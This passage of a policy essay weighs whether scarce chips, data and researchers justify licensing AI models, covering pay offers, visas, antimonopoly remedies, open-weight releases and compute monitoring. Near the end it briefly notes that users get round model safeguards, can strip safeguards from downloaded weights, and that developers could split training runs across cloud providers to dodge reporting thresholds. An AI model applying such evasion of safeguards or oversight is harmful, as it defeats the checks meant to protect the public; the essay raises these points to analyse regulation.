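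Researchers who publish papers are easier to count. In June 2026 Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart of the Hoover Institution found 356 researchers credited on the seven main papers from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, 31 of them on all seven. An author list may include people who did little, and it doesn't show how many others could have done the same work. Still, the count suggests that a company can build models near the frontier with a few hundred researchers and a much smaller core group.

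### What the pay offers show

The best-known figure comes from Altman, who said in June 2025 that Meta had offered many of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million and even more in yearly pay. Other figures are less direct. Fortune (2025) quoted an investor who had heard from several candidates that Meta's offers started at $2 million a year. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* describes packages worth up to $300 million over four years. Fortune reported that Meta did hire researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in summer 2025, and Mealha described the bidding as still under way in May 2026.

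Such offers show that laboratories think the people they want are hard to replace, but not how many others are nearly as good. A package of $300 million over four years costs $75 million a year, or about 1 per cent of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. If one researcher can make that compute 2 per cent more productive and the next candidate only 0.5 per cent, the first is worth $105 million a year more. Small differences in ability can therefore produce large differences in pay. Altman made a similar point when he said the high pay might last, given how much companies were spending on compute.

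Less famous people cost far less to hire. In the summer of 2025, Schons and colleagues gave eight firms a three-day research task that involved making a model forget selected information. Five earned at least a conditional recommendation for technical work on AI safety. Two of the eight worked for free, and the other six charged between $45 and $350 an hour. Even at $350 an hour, a 2,000-hour year costs $700,000, less than a hundredth of the largest pay packages.

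### Moves between companies

Researchers take what they know with them when they change employers. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes the network of people across the frontier laboratories as small and dense. It traces nearly every significant frontier model back through OpenAI, which had recruited heavily from Google Brain, one of Google's research groups. A rival can therefore gain a technique from a laboratory that can still use it.

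Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, measured such moves on a larger scale, using a database of about 535 million employment records to follow workers between firms in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They counted a move as AI-related if the job the worker left matched a list of AI keywords.

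In 2022 the top tenth of recruiting firms took 73 per cent of the AI workers who moved, up from 56 per cent in 2010. Past hiring also helped firms recruit. One estimate for the United States is that a firm that had hired ten times as many AI workers as another could expect to hire about eleven times as many new ones.

AI hiring was concentrated, but less so than hiring for other jobs, where the top tenth took about 83 per cent. The leading firms also changed more often in AI. About 73 per cent of the most central American firms kept that position from one year to the next, compared with about 90 per cent for other kinds of work. The data stop before the bidding of 2025, and the ten most central American firms included Walmart and JPMorgan Chase, so the results are a weak guide to the market for a few hundred star researchers.

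### Moves between countries

Many of the leading researchers in the United States come from China and have stayed. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) followed 100 Chinese researchers at American organisations whose work had appeared at NeurIPS 2019, a leading AI conference. According to KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, 87 were still in the United States by 2025, ten had gone back to China and three had moved elsewhere.

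This sample leaves out people who were still deciding where to go, and fewer of them now choose the United States. According to Stanford University's AI institute, HAI, the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89 per cent since 2017, and by 80 per cent in the last year. About half of the total fall therefore came in the last year. Fortune (2026) notes that more researchers were still entering the country than leaving it.

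Nearly 70 per cent of researchers with Chinese first degrees were still in China in 2025, more than double the share in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. A country can therefore run short of researchers even when their number is growing worldwide.

### Capable teams elsewhere

Of the DeepSeek researchers whose careers Johnston and Zegart could trace, 53.5 per cent had never worked outside Chinese institutions. DeepSeek evidently didn't need to recruit most of its staff from American laboratories. By March 2026 the best American model led its Chinese rivals by only 2.7 per cent on Stanford HAI's measure.

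Published methods help such teams. The median DeepSeek researcher had 681 citations in 2026, up from 249 a year earlier, partly because other researchers quickly took up the company's 2025 work. A laboratory that once would have needed to hire someone who knew those techniques can now read about them. But papers tend to omit failed experiments and much of the judgement needed to run a large cluster, which helps explain why companies still pay so much for experience.

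For star researchers who leave to start companies, at least, talent is not the main constraint. Axios' *Big-name AI founders could hit a wall* (2025) warned that they still have to find massive computing power, data and investors who will tolerate long losses.

### AI that does part of the research

AI may relieve the shortage by doing some of the researchers' work. In September 2026, in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" had risen from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic uses "leads" for work done at a level of autonomy it calls AL4, with people still supervising.

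Anthropic produced this figure about its own product and used its own models to rate the work. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months is too large for moderate errors to erase, unless the models consistently overrate Claude. But the figure measures a share of work and does not show that Anthropic needs 26 per cent fewer researchers.

The tasks that AI can complete have grown. When Schons and colleagues gave their three-day task to agents built on GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, every run scored between 30 and 40 per cent and failed. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR, an organisation that tests how long a task a model can complete, later found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours. It also cites a test of whether models can reproduce published research results from the original code and data, on which success rates rose from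 about 20 per cent in 2024 to nearly the maximum fifteen months later.

People can remain scarce at the steps that AI does not do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of code has become the bottleneck inside Anthropic. Under Amdahl's law, if writing code takes 60 per cent of a project's time and reviewing it takes 40, making the writing instantaneous speeds up the project only two and a half times, and the reviewers' time becomes more valuable.

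According to The Decoder, one future Anthropic considers is that companies of 100 people use AI to do the work of 10,000 or 100,000. The supply of researchers would then hardly limit the number of laboratories. But running so many AI workers takes chips, so part of the shortage would move from people to computing power.

### Why wages can allocate researchers

Skilled people easily pass the test's second question because their time is rival, meaning that an hour spent working for one employer is unavailable to another. They fail the third, which is whether there is harm that prices and contracts do not settle. If Meta hires a researcher from OpenAI, OpenAI loses her work and may have to pay her colleagues more to stay, but this is a pecuniary externality, meaning an effect that works through market prices. Employment contracts and trade-secret law already cover most of what OpenAI could complain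 about.

Researchers also choose where they work. The FCC can assign frequencies to stations and Singapore can assign power capacity to data centres, but no free country would force an engineer to work at a particular laboratory.

High pay will draw more people into the field, though training them takes years. Part of the shortage is permanent, as it is for violinists, because only 100 people can be among the best 100, even if a million researchers are excellent.

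A licence to develop models would increase the demand for skilled people without increasing the supply. Developers would need people to carry out the required tests, and the authority would need people to check them. Schons and colleagues regard access to technical talent as the bottleneck in safety work, and Senator Blumenthal worried in 2023 that a new agency would lack scientific expertise. The shortage of skilled people therefore does not justify introducing a licence, but it is a reason to keep any licence simple.

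### A professional licence for AI engineers

A licence can attach to people directly, as a doctor's does. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, proposes requiring engineers to hold a licence before they build commercial AI products. The profession would develop technical standards for different fields and police its own members. In her abstract, which Schneier quotes in *Licensing AI Engineers*, Sharma argues that this would deal with harms at their source, in engineering decisions.

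Her argument rests on competence and duty, so it doesn't depend on how many AI engineers there are. Engineers who might lose their licences have a reason to refuse when a manager tells them to skip a test, and the manager can't replace them with unlicensed ones.

The proposal has practical problems. Medical examiners can test whether a candidate recognises appendicitis, but nobody has found a reliable way to show that a frontier model is safe, so it is unclear what the hardest part of the examination would cover. It is also hard to assign responsibility when hundreds of people work on one model. A rule about commercial products would not apply to a volunteer who modifies a small open-weight model and gives the result away.

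Licensing would probably also reduce the supply of engineers. In *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, Kleiner and Soltas (2023) studied occupations that some American states license and others do not. They found that licensing raises wages and hours but reduces employment. On average, it reduces the net benefit that workers and consumers get from an occupation by 12 per cent.

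If a licence raises a price by $10, consumers value the improvement in quality at only about $8. Workers bear 70 per cent of the total cost, because higher wages repay only about 60 per cent of what they spend on the required training. According to the Minneapolis Fed, most of their loss is wages they forgo while they qualify.

These results don't settle the question for AI. They come from occupations that some states license and others don't, which excludes those licensed everywhere, such as medicine. They also concern workers and consumers, whereas the strongest reason to license AI engineers is possible harm to third parties. Still, supporters of Sharma's proposal should expect it to make engineers scarcer and more expensive, at least for some years. Sharma takes this risk seriously and devotes part of the article to countering professional protectionism.

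### Work visas

The H-1B visa lets an American employer hire a foreign specialist. A cap limits these visas to about 85,000 a year, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee for another year despite ongoing legal battle*. Officials used to choose applicants by lottery, but a December 2025 rule gives better odds to jobs with higher wages. The visa is a licence to work, issued in limited numbers, and the cap adds to any shortage of engineers in the United States.

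In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment for many new H-1B workers who were still abroad, and a year later he extended it to September 2027. National Law Review's *$100,000 H-1B Fee on Hold While Government's Appeal Proceeds* (2026) reports that a federal judge in Washington upheld the payment in December 2025, but one in Massachusetts struck it down in June 2026 as a tax the president had no power to impose. A judge in California also blocked it at the end of September. Hindustan Times' *US starts approving H-1B petitions without Trump's $100,000 fee* reports that by late October officials had begun to approve some petitions without the payment while the government appealed. The government has separately proposed a $103,265 fee for visas under the cap, which would also apply to people already in the country.

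These charges would matter little to the laboratories that offer researchers the most. A payment of $100,000 is 5 per cent of $2 million in annual pay but more than 80 per cent of a $120,000 salary, so it would mainly burden start-ups and other employers that hire less famous people. The best-known researchers can often use the O-1 visa instead, which has no annual cap.

The administration defends its restrictions by arguing that foreign workers have pushed down Americans' wages, which amounts to saying that employers have too many such workers to choose from. An engineer it turns away can do the same work in Toronto or Beijing. A government that wanted more engineers could admit more of them, but licensing AI developers would not change the visa cap.

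## Whether scarce inputs justify licensing the model

When Britain ran short of paper during the Second World War, the government rationed it by giving each publisher a share of the amount it had used before the war. Publishers still chose which books to print. Requiring a licence to write novels would have been a poor substitute for rationing, because novels used only part of the paper and a manuscript could wait until there was more.

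The scarcity of chips, data and researchers, which some people cite in reply to Wheeler, is also a weak reason for governments to license models. A chip or an hour of a researcher's time that one developer is using isn't available to another, so somebody has to decide who gets them, but a model licence doesn't allocate either. A developer without a licence could use its chips for something else, and a developer with one would still have to queue for more.

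The scarcity of an input could justify licensing the model if licensed models used nearly all of that input, or if officials could not monitor the input directly. Neither is true of computing power. Most of OpenAI's spending on computing power in 2024 did not directly produce a released model, and officials can count chips and megawatts, as the American export rules and Singapore's data-centre competition show.

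Two other premises are more promising. The first is that competing developers may waste scarce inputs by duplicating each other's work. The second is that scarce inputs may leave so few developers that those remaining need to be given the duties of a public utility, such as a railway or electricity company, which has to serve all customers on reasonable terms.

### What an antimonopoly policy would license

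In *Antimonopoly Tools for Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), law professors Sitaraman and Narechania propose treating parts of the AI industry as utilities. They divide the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They worry most about companies that operate in several layers. A cloud company that also sells models can charge rival developers more, give them worse service or copy their products. Investors may then avoid start-ups that depend on that company.

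Most of their remedies are not licences. Structural separation would stop a cloud company from also selling models, much as the Hepburn Act of 1906 stopped American railways from carrying most goods in which they had a stake. Equal-access rules would make cloud companies serve every customer on the same published terms, and would also apply to chip companies, at least until chips became easier to get. Other rules would make it easier for customers to switch cloud companies.

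The 2023 brief also suggests licences at several layers. Developers of certain models might have to show that the models work, do not endanger health and do not discriminate. Cloud companies might have to know their customers, as banks do, and check that developers offer fair prices and access. Applications might have to register with the model or cloud service they use.

Sitaraman and Narechania give three usual grounds for restricting entry to an industry: ensuring safety, preventing wasteful competition and providing universal service. The last two might depend on scarcity, but safety does not.

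The best argument for licensing models because inputs are scarce is that competition can waste those inputs. American railway companies spent heavily on competing lines and then cut prices until many went bankrupt or merged. Sitaraman and Narechania think that restricting entry might prevent similar waste among AI developers, who also have high fixed costs. Suppose ten laboratories each use 32,000 chips for three months to train a model. If the government licensed only one laboratory and made it share the result, the other 288,000 chips would be free for other work.

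But the licensed laboratory could use the spare chips for a bigger run, because the licence would not limit its computing. The ten runs would not be exact duplicates either, because laboratories try different methods and learn from each other's successes. Other developers also overtake a model within months, whereas a railway line lasts for decades, so protecting one developer from competition would preserve little of lasting value. Publishing the weights would save some of the same chips without excluding anybody, because other developers could build on the finished model.

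The universal-service argument comes from industries such as electricity, where supplying a remote farm costs more than supplying a city flat. If competitors take all the city customers, the company serving the farm loses the profits that would pay for its connection. A chatbot costs about the same to run for either household. Languages with few speakers are a closer parallel, because few customers share the cost of making a model good at them, but a government can pay for that work directly.

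Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, keep the other remedies but have no separate section on licensing. They mention that requiring everyone who uses a model or cloud service to hold a licence could restrict use to trained people, and they concede in a footnote that such requirements might raise barriers to entry.

A government can impose utility duties without requiring a licence. Congress banned unjust discrimination by railways in 1887 and in 1906 restricted the goods they could carry, but it did not require federal permission to build new lines until 1920. A government could likewise order cloud companies to treat customers equally without deciding who may build a model.

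### How strongly AI tends towards monopoly

A natural monopoly is a market that one company can supply more cheaply than several could. Water pipes are the standard example, because a second network would double the cost of digging up the streets without bringing anyone more water. AI models share some of this cost structure, since training a model costs a great deal and serving each additional customer costs comparatively little.

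Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, concluded that the most capable models tend towards natural monopoly, partly because talent, data and computing power are limited. The scarcity argument for licensing depends on this link between scarce inputs and monopoly. But Vipra and Korinek wanted competition authorities to keep the market open to challengers and prevent a model monopoly from spreading to the products built on it. They did not recommend limiting the number of developers.

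*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra 2024), a revision of their paper from a year earlier, cites an estimate that spending on compute for the largest models had grown about threefold a year for 15 years. Suppose customers pay developers $10 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and each developer must spend $2 billion a year on training to keep up. The market can then support five developers. If training costs triple and the market does not grow, it can support only one, but if the market also triples, it can still support five. Korinek and Vipra could not say whether training costs or the market would grow faster.

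By then the evidence pointed towards competition. GPT-4 had been well ahead of other models in September 2023, but by November 2024 sixteen laboratories had surpassed its original version on a popular leaderboard. People using the leaderboard choose the better of two answers, and the site converts their choices into ratings like those of chess players. The best model, from OpenAI, led Google's by 37 points, so its chance of winning a comparison between the two was 1/(1 + 10^(−37/400)), or about 55 per cent. OpenAI had also cut the price of a given amount of output by 92 per cent in less than 20 months, which a company with real power over its customers would have had little reason to do.

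In *Antimonopoly and Artificial Intelligence*, Sitaraman himself describes DeepSeek as a small Chinese firm that matched or exceeded American companies with a fraction of their resources. That comparison may overstate the gap in resources, because the widely quoted cost of about $5.6 million for one DeepSeek model covered only the final training run. By 2026, though, two other newcomers, Moonshot and a university in Abu Dhabi, had also released strong open-weight models, and a third, Thinking Machines Lab, had published its first.

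These cases show that there are still more than two capable developers despite scarce inputs, but they don't show that entry is cheap. xAI reached third place on the 2024 leaderboard within 17 months of its founding, but it had the backing of Elon Musk, one of the world's richest people. Most of the newcomers have come close to the best closed models without overtaking them.

Korinek and Vipra also describe how a laboratory with the best model can use it to build the next one faster, so its lead may grow each time. Anthropic's report that Claude now leads about a quarter of the company's AI research and development makes this more plausible than it was in 2024. But measurements up to July 2026 do not show open models falling steadily further behind, as they would if this effect were already strong.

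### Why open releases may leave suppliers in control

Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models can solve the problem of concentration. They draw on David Gray Widder and colleagues, who argue that openness can strengthen large technology companies. Anyone who downloads a model still needs chips and, usually, a cloud company, so publishing more weights does not reduce the power of the companies that control those resources.

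Large companies can also profit from other people's open work. In 2019 Amazon released a database service modelled on MongoDB, an open-source database, and competed with the company behind it. Meta published PyTorch, a set of tools for building models, and many researchers adopted it. Widder and colleagues point out that Meta can now easily use the models outsiders build with it.

Publishing Kimi K3's weights eased Moonshot's shortage of computing capacity, but it also sent business to companies that already owned machines. Moonshot's separate agreement for large hosting businesses looks like an attempt to avoid what happened to MongoDB.

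Other evidence for the critique is weaker. Narechania and Sitaraman note that Linux, an open-source operating system, never seriously challenged Microsoft on desktop computers. But Linux runs most of the world's servers, including many owned by the big cloud companies. It succeeded as a technology without reducing those companies' power, which supports Widder's argument better than the desktop example does. Narechania and Sitaraman also wrote that open models might quickly fall behind closed ones from companies active in several layers, but two years later the average gap between open and closed models was about four months.

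Open models still help competition among the companies that build on them. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, November 2026 version) cites a Hugging Face count from August 2026 of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Many of these may have no users, but they suggest that a shortage of chips has not kept people from adapting models. The critique of openness is therefore right about chips and cloud computing but much less persuasive about models. It supports rules for the companies that control the inputs, but gives no reason to license the people who download a model.

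### How openness affects prices

Xu and colleagues use a mathematical model to show how requiring developers to be more open could fail to increase competition. An established developer sets a fee and decides how much technical information to publish. A second company, the deployer, adapts the developer's AI model for its own customers and gets better at working with that model with experience. A rival developer then enters the market. Published information makes the original model easier to adapt, but some of it also makes the rival's model easier to adopt.

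The developer's best strategy depends on how much the deployer gains from experience:

1. If it gains little, the developer publishes everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the deployer will leave.
2. If it gains more, the developer keeps the fee high but publishes less, so that switching is harder.
3. If it gains a great deal, the developer charges a low fee and publishes more, though not everything. The low fee encourages the deployer to build up experience that will later make it want to stay.

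A rule requiring full openness can remove the developer's reason to charge a low fee at the start, because the developer can no longer keep the deployer. The developer then raises the fee, and the deployer may do less to adapt the model even though adaptation has become easier. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap if society loses more early on than it later gains from easier switching. The trap can disappear if the deployer's experience is also useful with the rival's model.

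A subsidy can have a similar effect. Suppose the deployer pays $10 for some amount of use and the government offers to cover $2. If the developer then raises its fee to $13, the deployer pays $11, which is $1 more than before. In the mathematical model, a developer that would otherwise charge a low fee can raise it by more than the subsidy and also become less open.

These results show what might happen but not how often. The basic version has only one deployer, assumes that a rival arrives and leaves out any shortage of chips, so it cannot show whether scarce inputs keep rivals away. But it does give a good reason to watch prices after imposing a duty. Narechania and Sitaraman make the related point that equal access is worth little if a supplier can set a price that nobody can pay.

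### Licences that protect their holders

Wheeler thinks licensing would make concentration worse. In his Brookings essay, he draws on his experience at the FCC to argue that spectrum licences came to serve the companies that held them. Broadcasting licences were originally meant to encourage competition, fairness and a variety of voices, as well as to prevent interference. Over time, he writes, the industry got these obligations weakened or removed but kept its exclusive rights. Those rights made licence holders rich, and they used their wealth to gain political influence and protect their position.

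The history of taxi medallions supports him, because owners who had paid heavily to be protected from competitors had a strong reason to defend that protection. But spectrum licences and medallions are both limited in number, and Altman proposed no quota. A licence without a quota, such as a driving licence, doesn't make its holder rich, because other people can get one too.

A qualification licence can still favour established companies if much of its cost is fixed. Required tests costing $20 million would equal about 0.3 per cent of the $7 billion OpenAI spent on compute in 2024, but 14 per cent of the $139 million a newcomer might pay for the example training run. Established companies also have more staff to deal with officials, who may rely on those companies' experts to write the tests.

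Large companies can influence governments without a licensing system. Economic Policy's *AI monopolies*, a summary of Korinek and Vipra's work, warns that AI monopolies could become powerful enough to steer regulation in their favour. Such companies could weaken an equal-access rule, just as broadcasters weakened their obligations. But an agency that decides who may enter the market can help an established company more than an agency that only enforces equal access, because it can keep competitors out. Wheeler's objection therefore applies more strongly to licences that leave officials a lot of discretion than to a simple test that any competent developer can pass.

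### Which shortage each remedy relieves

The table compares a model licence with three alternatives. It assumes an ordinary qualification licence with no access duties attached.

| Remedy | Chips and power | Data | Skilled people | Number of independent developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model licence | No relief | No relief | More demand for testers | Probably fewer |
| Access duties on chip and cloud companies | Shares existing supply more evenly | No relief | No relief | More, if newcomers can pay |
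| Merger control | No extra supply | Can keep large collections in separate hands | Can keep teams independent | Prevents some losses |
| Public compute and models | Adds supply slowly | Can publish data for everyone | Can help train researchers | More, mostly small ones |

Access duties deal most directly with the complaint that large customers get chips first. If buyers order 300,000 chips and a supplier has 100,000, an equal-treatment rule could give each buyer a third of its order, but it wouldn't increase the supply. Buyers might also inflate their orders to get a bigger share, as applicants did in the Texas electricity queue, so the rule would need deposits or some other check.

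Separating cloud companies from model developers would remove the cloud companies' incentive to favour their own models. But if it also barred them from investing in developers, it would cut off some of the funding that lets independent laboratories compete with Google. Korinek and Vipra list Amazon and Alphabet among Anthropic's investors and Microsoft among OpenAI's. Separation could also raise prices, because two companies would each add a profit margin where a combined company would add only one.

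Competition authorities can challenge exclusive contracts as well as mergers. In 2024 Korinek and Vipra raised concerns about Microsoft's exclusive right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, which Microsoft gave up for new capacity in January 2025. Other deals work like takeovers without being formal purchases. In March 2024 Microsoft hired the co-founders and most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI, and agreed to pay Inflection $650 million for the use of its technology. Britain's competition authority decided that this counted as a merger but allowed it.

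Merger control can keep a capable team independent, but the team still needs money for chips. Korinek and Vipra suspect that the rising cost of training contributed to the deals for Inflection and two similar start-ups. If a start-up can't afford to continue alone, blocking its sale may only force it to shut down.

Public computing can add supply, though at first the government has to buy chips that others also want. Narechania and Sitaraman warn that a public programme that only rents machines from the largest cloud companies may strengthen those companies further. They prefer government-owned machines, and also suggest customer-owned cooperatives. Several small developers might share a data centre, for example. Public money can benefit more people when it pays for a model and its training data, because any number of people can use them once they are published.

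### When a licence would help or harm competition

Licensing AI models could reduce concentration if the authority used licences against companies that are already powerful. The authority might refuse a licence to a developer that owns a large cloud business, or require licence holders to serve all customers on equal terms. It could enforce that requirement by threatening to withdraw the licence, which would deter a rich company more than a fine.

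If thousands of businesses depend on a developer's model, officials would hesitate to carry out that threat, because withdrawing the licence would harm those businesses and leave the market with one fewer competitor. The developer would know this, so the threat would have less effect. A direct ban on combining the two businesses, or a duty of equal access with large daily fines, would be easier to use.

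A licence might also help an unknown developer win customers. A hospital that cannot test a model itself may buy from a famous company to be safe, and official approval could persuade it to consider a newcomer. But a voluntary certificate would give the hospital the same information, and developers with other kinds of customers could choose not to get one.

Exempting small developers from licensing would give them an advantage over large ones, which was partly the purpose of Altman's threshold. But a developer would lose that advantage once it grew large enough to challenge the leaders, which is when the exemption would help competition most.

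Licensing would harm competition most if the authority capped the number of licence holders, approved companies slowly or set conditions that open developers could not meet. If a newcomer is four months behind leaders that already have licences, and needs six months to get its first, its model will be ten months behind when customers can first use it. A requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model after release would be worse, because nobody can recall weights that other people have downloaded. It would exclude every developer of open-weight models, including those whose free models now put pressure on the largest companies' prices.

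## Licensing on grounds of danger, and what it can reach

Altman and most other people who want to license AI argue that it is dangerous, not that it is scarce. A government can license an activity because it is dangerous, whether or not it is scarce. In 1937 an American company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold the syrup without testing its safety. More than 100 people died. The law did not require a safety test, so officials could prosecute the company only for calling the product an elixir, which implied that it contained alcohol. The next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it.

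The syrup was poisonous regardless of how scarce medicines were. But danger alone does not justify a licence, which is why shops don't need one to sell kitchen knives. The case for licensing is strong when the harm is severe, cannot be put right, and falls on people who did not accept the risk or could not judge it. The authority also needs a test that separates safe applicants from unsafe ones, and a way to stop people who skip it.

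A licence justified by danger would be a qualification licence with no quota, so the number of free models is no argument against it. Wheeler's other point, that people can escape a licence by running models they have downloaded, is much harder to answer.

### The case for licensing frontier models

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, set out the argument from danger in detail soon after Altman's testimony. They are concerned with highly capable general models that could threaten public safety, for instance by helping someone without training to make a new biological weapon. Such models are hard to regulate, they argue, for these reasons:

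1. Developers may not know what a model can do. Some abilities appear suddenly as models grow, and users discover others after release. People found, for example, that models solved more problems when told to reason step by step.
2. Developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model, because users keep finding ways round the safeguards.
3. Capabilities spread quickly. Running a model costs far less than training one, so many more people could misuse a dangerous model than could build it.

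Anderljung and colleagues want governments to set and enforce safety standards and to make developers report what they are building. Licensing is the strictest form of enforcement they consider. They would use it only for the riskiest activities, where there is evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker measures look inadequate. In 2023 they thought that licensing the models of the day might be too burdensome for the risk involved.

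They distinguish a licence to deploy a model widely from a licence to develop one. The deployment licence would work like drug approval, requiring the developer to meet the safety standards before release. The development licence would apply earlier, because thieves can steal a model before its release and a company can do harm with a model it uses only internally. A developer might have to protect its weights from theft and assess the risks before each training run. American law provides precedents for this by requiring a special certificate to fly an experimental aircraft and by making laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens register and accept inspections.

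The history of LLaMA, Wheeler's leading example of a free model, supports the second kind of licence. Meta at first gave the weights only to researchers who applied for them. Anderljung and colleagues recount that within a week people had posted them on several websites, in breach of Meta's terms. A licence for public release would not have prevented this, because Meta had not released the weights to the public, but a rule about how developers store and share weights might have.

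The comparison with drug licensing is weakest in testing. A clinical trial measures what a medicine does to people like those who will take it. Anderljung and colleagues concede that a model can do too many things for anyone to test them all, and in 2023 they knew of no comprehensive set of tests for dangerous capabilities. An examiner who sees a model design a working weapon has good reason to refuse a licence, but learns much less if the model fails, because it might succeed with a better prompt or further training. A model licence would therefore offer weaker assurance than a drug approval, though it could still catch the most obvious dangers.

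The paper's contributors included employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, which could more easily afford to comply with a licensing law than most of their rivals. This is a reason to examine the proposal's details closely, but it does not make the argument wrong. Anderljung and colleagues warn that regulation can strengthen established companies, and they suggest subsidies to help smaller developers comply.

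### Why open release is a special case

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) apply the argument to open release. They accept that publishing software has usually done much more good than harm, and that open models spread control over AI more widely and let outsiders check developers' claims. But they expect some future models to be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially".

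A company that runs a model on its own servers can filter requests, ban a customer or withdraw the model. Once it publishes the weights, it can't do any of this to other people's copies. Users with the right skills can remove the safeguards and train the model further on any data they choose. If the developer later finds a flaw and publishes a corrected version, nobody has to install it, and a criminal who benefits from the flaw has good reason to keep the old version.

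Supporters of openness often answer that publication helps defenders. Publishing a program's code lets many people look for mistakes, which are often quick to correct. Seger and colleagues think this works less well for highly capable models, because researchers need much more time and money to find a model's weaknesses and often cannot fix them easily. They suggest that a developer could first give access to selected researchers or release a model in stages, and publish the weights later if society has become better at coping with the risks.

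Narayanan and Kapoor (2023) argue in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks* that restricting models also has dangers. If thousands of applications use the same closed model, one weakness can expose them all. They add that experience in computer security favours dealing with problems openly over hoping nobody notices them. This is a good argument against licensing models in general. It is less persuasive for a model that could help someone make a pathogen, because outsiders who study the model's flaws cannot protect people from the pathogen.

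No one can recall a published model. This is a strong reason to require permission before release, since a fine or an inspection afterwards would come too late. It also means that withdrawing the licence after release achieves very little.

### Pirate stations and private copies

Wheeler compares developers who use open models without permission to pirate radio stations. But pirates are fairly easy to catch, because a station has to transmit to reach listeners, and inspectors can trace the signal that causes interference to the aerial. Once the transmitter is off, the interference stops. Since 2020 the FCC has been able to fine a pirate up to $2 million, and to penalise landlords who knowingly let one broadcast from their property.

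A person who runs a downloaded model sends out no such signal. Someone looking for flaws in a hospital's software can do all the work on privately owned machines, and the hospital may learn of it only when the attack begins. Seizing the computer also leaves other copies of the model unaffected. If inspectors shut down 9,999 of 10,000 pirate stations, interference would almost disappear, but if they deleted 9,999 of 10,000 copies of Kimi K3, the owner of the last one could supply a replacement in an afternoon.

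Even so, the authorities could put pressure on hosting companies, as they can on a pirate radio station's landlord. Running K3 at a useful speed takes something like 16 H200 chips, so most people who use it go through a hosting company, which has an address and a bank account. A government could forbid these companies to offer an unlicensed model and order websites such as Hugging Face to take down the weights. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that mandatory safety reviews would have no force without a ban on open models that fail them. It also quotes the reporter Tony Peng's objection that published weights spread around the world in minutes, and that an American ban would stop only legitimate American companies and researchers.

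Peng is right about determined users, but a ban would stop many careless and opportunistic ones. How much that helps depends on the danger. If the danger is fraud, and each fraudster does limited damage, removing a model from well-known websites could prevent much of the harm. If one person with a copy could help to start an epidemic, 99 per cent compliance would not be enough. A takedown order would also be least effective against small models, which anyone can run on a laptop.

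### Counting and withholding computing power

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a licence would be unenforceable even before a model is released. Malicious developers would ignore it, so officials would have to watch data centres for unlicensed training runs. As training became cheaper, they would have to watch more data centres, which would require increasingly intrusive surveillance and unprecedented international cooperation. They think limiting the licence to the most powerful models would delay these problems by a few years at most.

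Narayanan and Kapoor's main example in 2023 was Falcon, then one of the most capable open models. Its developers used 384 Nvidia A100 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours. At Amazon's prices at the time, $1.44 to $4.10 per chip-hour, that would cost $0.8 million to $2.3 million. Narayanan and Kapoor put the cost below $1 million because large customers pay less.

Training Falcon would now be cheaper. It had 40 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, so at 6 FLOP per parameter per token it took about 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. An H200 doing 400 trillion operations a second would take about 167,000 hours, which would cost about $330,000 at $2 an hour.

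Falcon is now far behind the frontier, so newer models are a better guide. By Epoch AI's rough estimates of the computing used, the final training run for GPT-5 would cost about $92 million at the same price, and the one for Kimi K2.5, a nearly equal model released less than six months later, about $8 million. These figures leave out salaries and failed experiments, but they show the fall in cost that Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. The fall was faster than in their own long-term example, in which the cost of training an image classifier to a fixed standard fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 15 months.

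Sastry, Heim and colleagues give the best-known reply in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They argue that computing power is easier to regulate than data and algorithms, which are easy to copy and hide. Large training runs can be detected because they use thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Access to computing power can also be denied, the chips are easy to count, and only a few companies make the most advanced ones. So a government could require cloud companies to report very large training runs, and could have computing power withheld from unlicensed developers.

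The United States already withholds computing power from some foreign developers, and Moonshot's cancelled lease of Blackwell chips suggests that its rules have some effect. Sastry and colleagues warn that badly designed controls could invade privacy and concentrate power.

The amount of monitoring required depends on the threshold. A three-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the level Anderljung and colleagues suggested as a starting point, needs about 32,000 H200s and 41 megawatts before cooling. Few buildings in the world can hold such a cluster, and inspecting them would hardly be draconian. A run like the one for Kimi K2.5 needs about 1,900 chips and little more than 2 megawatts. In about six months, American officials approved enough chips for China to build about 470 clusters of that smaller size.

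The number of places to watch would keep growing if the threshold followed a fixed level of danger. If the computing needed for a given capability fell by two-thirds a year, a run that takes 32,000 chips today would take about 3,600 in two years and 400 in four. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them saw a reportable amount, unless the authority combined their reports. A developer with its own chips in another country would not need to deal with an American cloud company.

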